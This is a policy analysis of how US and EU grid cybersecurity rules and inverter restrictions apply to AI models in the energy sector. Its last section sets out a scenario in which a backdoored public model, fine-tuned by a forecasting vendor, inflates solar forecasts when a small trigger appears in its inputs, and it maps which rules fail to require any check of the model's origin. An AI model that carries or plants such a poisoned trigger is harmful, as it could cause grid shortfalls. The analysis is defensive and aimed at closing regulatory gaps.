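Some AI models might not need the CIP-010 check. According to Barragan's *Supply Chain Considerations*, the check covers operating systems, firmware, commercially available software, open-source software and security patches. CIP-010 lists custom software separately and doesn't require the check for it. The standard doesn't mention models, but one that a vendor trains for a single utility might count as custom software.

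### What FERC ordered in 2025

FERC (2025) told NERC in September 2025 to strengthen the supply-chain standards. Utilities will have to reassess existing vendors periodically and repeat a risk assessment if too much time passes between buying equipment and installing it. They will also have to document, track and respond to the risks they find. NERC must extend the standards to other devices on the same protected networks, which now get only some of the protections.

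NERC's proposals are due in March 2027, 18 months from the date of the order. FERC's summary counts from the date the order took effect, which would make them due that May. FERC then has to approve the proposals, and utilities will need time to comply.

FERC dropped the proposal that would have helped most against a poisoned model, a requirement that utilities check whether vendors' information is complete and accurate. FERC had reasoned that a risk assessment based on false information is worth little. Amazon's cloud business and several others supported the proposal. Public power utilities objected that they have limited influence over vendors, that outside assessments are expensive, and that they could not easily prove to an auditor that they had checked enough. Speakers at a FERC workshop largely agreed that a mandatory check was not the best approach, and several preferred a shared library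 of vendor information.

The objection that utilities lack influence over vendors is fair, since a small utility can't make a large cloud company reveal its training data. But as a result, a utility can accept a vendor's statement about where a model came from without testing it, and FERC only encourages utilities to do more.

### Why small systems fall outside

NERC's standards cover the "bulk electric system", which broadly means equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more. A solar farm normally has to exceed about 75 MW to count. NERC sorts the control systems into high, medium and low impact groups. CIP-013 and the CIP-010 software check cover only the high and medium groups. A power plant usually needs at least 1,500 MW at one site to reach the medium group.

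Utilities have lighter duties for low-impact systems. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes two requirements on vendors' remote access added in the standard CIP-003-9. A utility must be able to detect and cut off that access, but it doesn't have to verify the vendor's software.

Home equipment is outside the system altogether, because the federal law behind the standards excludes local distribution. Suppose one company controls 300,000 home batteries of 5 kW each:

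300,000 × 5 kW = 1,500 MW

Together, the batteries reach the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium-impact power plant, but each one is far too small to count as part of the bulk electric system. About 136,000 car chargers running at 11 kW would add up to the same load. The grid simulations suggest that the effect of switching all the devices at once depends on their combined capacity, but the standards were built around large plants. State regulators can fill some of this gap, but their rules differ. The federal law doesn't apply to Hawaii, so the Oahu grid in Raymaker and colleagues' study is outside it whatever the size of the equipment.

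### European rules for companies and products

The IEA names three EU laws that already deal with cybersecurity risks to inverters and other energy equipment. Two apply mainly to companies and one to products.

The NIS2 Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by October 2024, covers medium-sized and large companies in important sectors. In electricity, these include grid operators, producers, charge-point operators and companies that manage many small batteries as a group. NIS2 could therefore cover the company with 300,000 batteries, but not the households that own them. Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including for their supply chains, and consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. If a supplier downloaded a public model, the model's developer is not a direct supplier to the company.

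The network code on cybersecurity, a 2024 regulation, concentrates on companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries. It covers purchasing in more detail. For example, its supply-chain controls are meant to cover a supplier's risk profile, the right to audit its development work, and whether a buyer can trace how security requirements were applied from development to delivery. Grid operators draft the detailed controls, so a buyer's actual duties depend on the final versions. Tracing security requirements also differs somewhat from tracing a model's training data.

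The Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost any product with software that connects to a network, even a 5 kW inverter on a garage roof. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. The main requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, include security updates, an SBOM covering at least the product's top-level components, and "due diligence" on components from other companies, including open-source ones. These requirements also cover a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

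The Act leaves out medical devices and most road vehicles because other EU laws already set cybersecurity requirements for them. Inverters had no comparable law, so the Act covers them. However, they are not on its lists of important or critical products, so a manufacturer can normally assess its own inverters without an outside inspector. An SBOM need not mention a model's weights, and nobody has yet shown how much due diligence on a downloaded model would be enough. Most inverters sold before December 2027 will be subject only to the reporting duties.

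### Restrictions on high-risk inverters

In April 2026 the European Commission adopted interim guidance that bars EU funding for projects with inverters from "high-risk" suppliers. pv Europe's *EU funding closed to Chinese inverters, official word pending* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major supplier. The guidance also covers companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever their factories are. It applies to projects in places such as North Africa and the Western Balkans if they connect to the European grid. ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026) reports that the ban includes the converters in battery storage systems.

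According to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, new projects connected to the EU grid were supposed to exclude these suppliers immediately. Projects already in preparation had a grace period and could keep them if the Commission was notified by 1 May 2026 and the project was submitted for a decision before 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no connection to its grid have until 15 April 2027. The Commission can grant exceptions, for instance if changing supplier would delay a project by more than a year.

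The rule is a condition on EU funding, so a developer that uses only private money can still buy Chinese inverters. CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* adds that projects with signed financing don't appear to need to replace anything, although refinancing later with EU money could bring them under the rule.

The policy may still change a good deal. Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was standing by the November deadline. Later that month, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) described a draft plan to assess suppliers one by one. In October an expert group recommended much broader restrictions, covering high-risk components and software in every part of the solar market, including small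 plug-in panels (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026)).

In July the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, which stops new models from getting the authorisation they need. The FCC (2026) applied this to all inverters made abroad, whoever owns the manufacturer, so German inverters are subject to the same restriction as Chinese ones. The only exceptions are inverters that the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of War approves.

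In August the FCC limited the restriction to inverters that can both feed the utility grid and accept a communication component, wired or wireless. It also exempted inverters that qualify for a particular manufacturing tax credit. An inverter made in the United States counts as domestic if domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Its communication module, the part an attacker would most want to compromise, could still be foreign.

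A separate American law from December 2025 bars the use of defence funds to buy inverters from countries of concern, including China, according to the IEA.

### The blackout argument and the objections

The Commission argues that a hostile government could use inverters to cause blackouts. *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026) quotes an unnamed EU official who called this a worst case and said that some of the evidence from member states was classified. The public evidence supports the claim that someone who controlled several gigawatts could do serious damage, but it doesn't show that any government plans to. Reports of hidden devices in inverters remain weakly supported.

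Cost is probably the least serious objection for large projects. Analysts' estimates of how much more European inverters cost range from 10–20% in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) to 20–40% in Euronext's *EU curbs Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*. But inverters make up only about 5% of the cost of a large solar project, so even a 40% increase would add 2% to the total. The IEA estimates a larger increase for homes, at 3–4% for ordinary rooftop systems and around 20% for those with microinverters or hybrid inverters. This would matter if the EU followed its expert group's advice.

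Project delays may cost more than the inverters themselves. In July the solar industry complained that projects were waiting for written guidance it still had not received (TaiyangNews, *SolarPower Europe Seeks Clarity On EU Inverter Funding Ban*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to reduce new solar and storage installations in the EU by 3% between 2027 and 2030 (*EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026)). It forecasts a reduction of at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe (Energy Global, *Wood Mackenzie*).

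The bigger problem is how much equipment the rule leaves alone. S&P Global gives European demand as about 60 GW of inverters a year, with more than 80% coming from Chinese suppliers, and estimates that the ban will affect around 20% of projects. If those projects account for 20% of capacity and use Chinese inverters as often as the rest, the rule would replace roughly:

60 GW × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 10 GW a year

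That would leave about 38 GW of new Chinese inverters every year, on top of those already installed. The decision could replace more inverters than this estimate assumes, because the affected projects are mostly large. Still, the remainder would be many times the 3 GW that analysts consider a danger to the European grid. Officials told Pacheco that the decision was a "first step". The American restriction also doesn't cover installed inverters or any model that the FCC has already authorised (Martin, 2026, *Foreign Inverter Ban*).

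Those older American models can also keep receiving updates. According to Stoel Rives' *It Happened*, the FCC allowed software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least January 2029, because cutting off security patches would defeat the purpose. Allowing these updates seems right, but it keeps open the route a malicious update would use.

The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels objects to the EU judging suppliers by country at all, and calls for "technology neutrality and non-discrimination". It has an obvious interest, but an inspector would also want to know what hardware and software a device contains, because a European manufacturer can buy a compromised chip or build on a poisoned AI model, and a Chinese inverter may be sound.

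An inspection shows what an inverter contains today but reveals very little about next month's update, so it makes sense to ask which company controls the updates and whether a government could force it to act. The Commission's draft revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act takes this approach. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* lists some of the draft's criteria for designating a country, such as laws on reporting vulnerabilities in advance and a lack of legal remedies.

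Restricting remote access would address the blackout risk more directly than either test. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026) asks for mandatory security controls and limits on controlling EU solar systems from outside the EU. Lithuania already restricts the remote control of inverters. Since May 2026 its rules have also applied to existing installations, some of which need new equipment to comply. Unlike the funding rule, this protects the grid from inverters that are already installed. Even with remote access restricted, someone still has to check updates before delivering them to the inverters.

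### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Of these documents, only the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its international partners is specifically about AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as a substation's controllers. Its four principles are to understand AI's risks, decide whether a particular use is worth them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes.

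It isn't legally binding, and CISA doesn't enforce NERC's standards. The recommendations could gain some force indirectly if utilities copied them into their contracts or if a European regulator used them to decide what counts as an "appropriate" measure under NIS2.

### A poisoned forecast from the cloud

Suppose a utility buys solar forecasts from a cloud company. The company built its model by fine-tuning a free one from a public site, and somebody had poisoned that model before it was posted. When a small distortion appears in the recent readings, the company's model predicts far too much solar power for the next evening, much as in the GridTroj simulations. The cloud company doesn't know the model is poisoned, and every hour it sends the utility its forecasts as a table of numbers over a secure connection.

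In North America, the CIP-010 check does not apply because the utility has not installed any software. The numbers it receives are data, and they did come from the vendor.

Whether CIP-013 covers a forecasting service is less clear. The standard protects systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, although NERC's petition for the first version described its subject as including computing and networking services for grid operations, which could include forecasting. A forecast for tomorrow evening probably doesn't qualify, but one that automatically adjusts generators every five minutes might. If it does, the utility would have to assess the vendor's risks before buying, but it could use a questionnaire and, after FERC's decision, would not have to check the answers.

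In Europe, NIS2 would probably apply to both companies if they are large enough. A regulator could ask the cloud company how it chose its base model, but it would have to think of the question. The company would then have trouble defending simply downloading the model as an appropriate measure. The Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't apply, since this is a stand-alone service and not part of a product. If an inverter manufacturer offered the same forecasts as a function of its inverters, the Act could cover them.

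| Rule | Does it cover the forecasting service? | Duty to check the model's provenance |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010 | No, nothing is installed | None |
| CIP-013 | Probably not for day-ahead forecasts | None stated |
| NIS2 | Probably, for both companies | None stated, but a regulator may ask |
| Network code | If the utility and the process are important enough | Depends on the detailed controls |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not for a stand-alone service | Due diligence on components, if it applies |
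| EU and US inverter restrictions | No | None |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Yes | None, because it is voluntary |

The AI Act's duty to protect pretrained components would help only if the forecast counted as a safety component of the electricity supply, and the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

So no rule now in force expressly requires anyone to find out where this model came from. The utility could use its contract to require the vendor to disclose the base model's name and hash and the sources of the training data, and to give notice before either changes. It could also compare the forecasts with those from its own simple statistical model, which would catch a large error even if the vendor's paperwork was wrong.

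The reserves that grid operators hold for accidents offer some protection too. If one utility expects 200 MW of solar power that never arrives, the operator can probably cover the shortfall at some expense. If 20 utilities on the same grid buy from the same vendor, they could be short by a combined 4,000 MW on the same evening. NIS2 allows EU authorities to jointly assess a critical supply chain, and this kind of review is the most likely to reveal that all 20 depend on one model.
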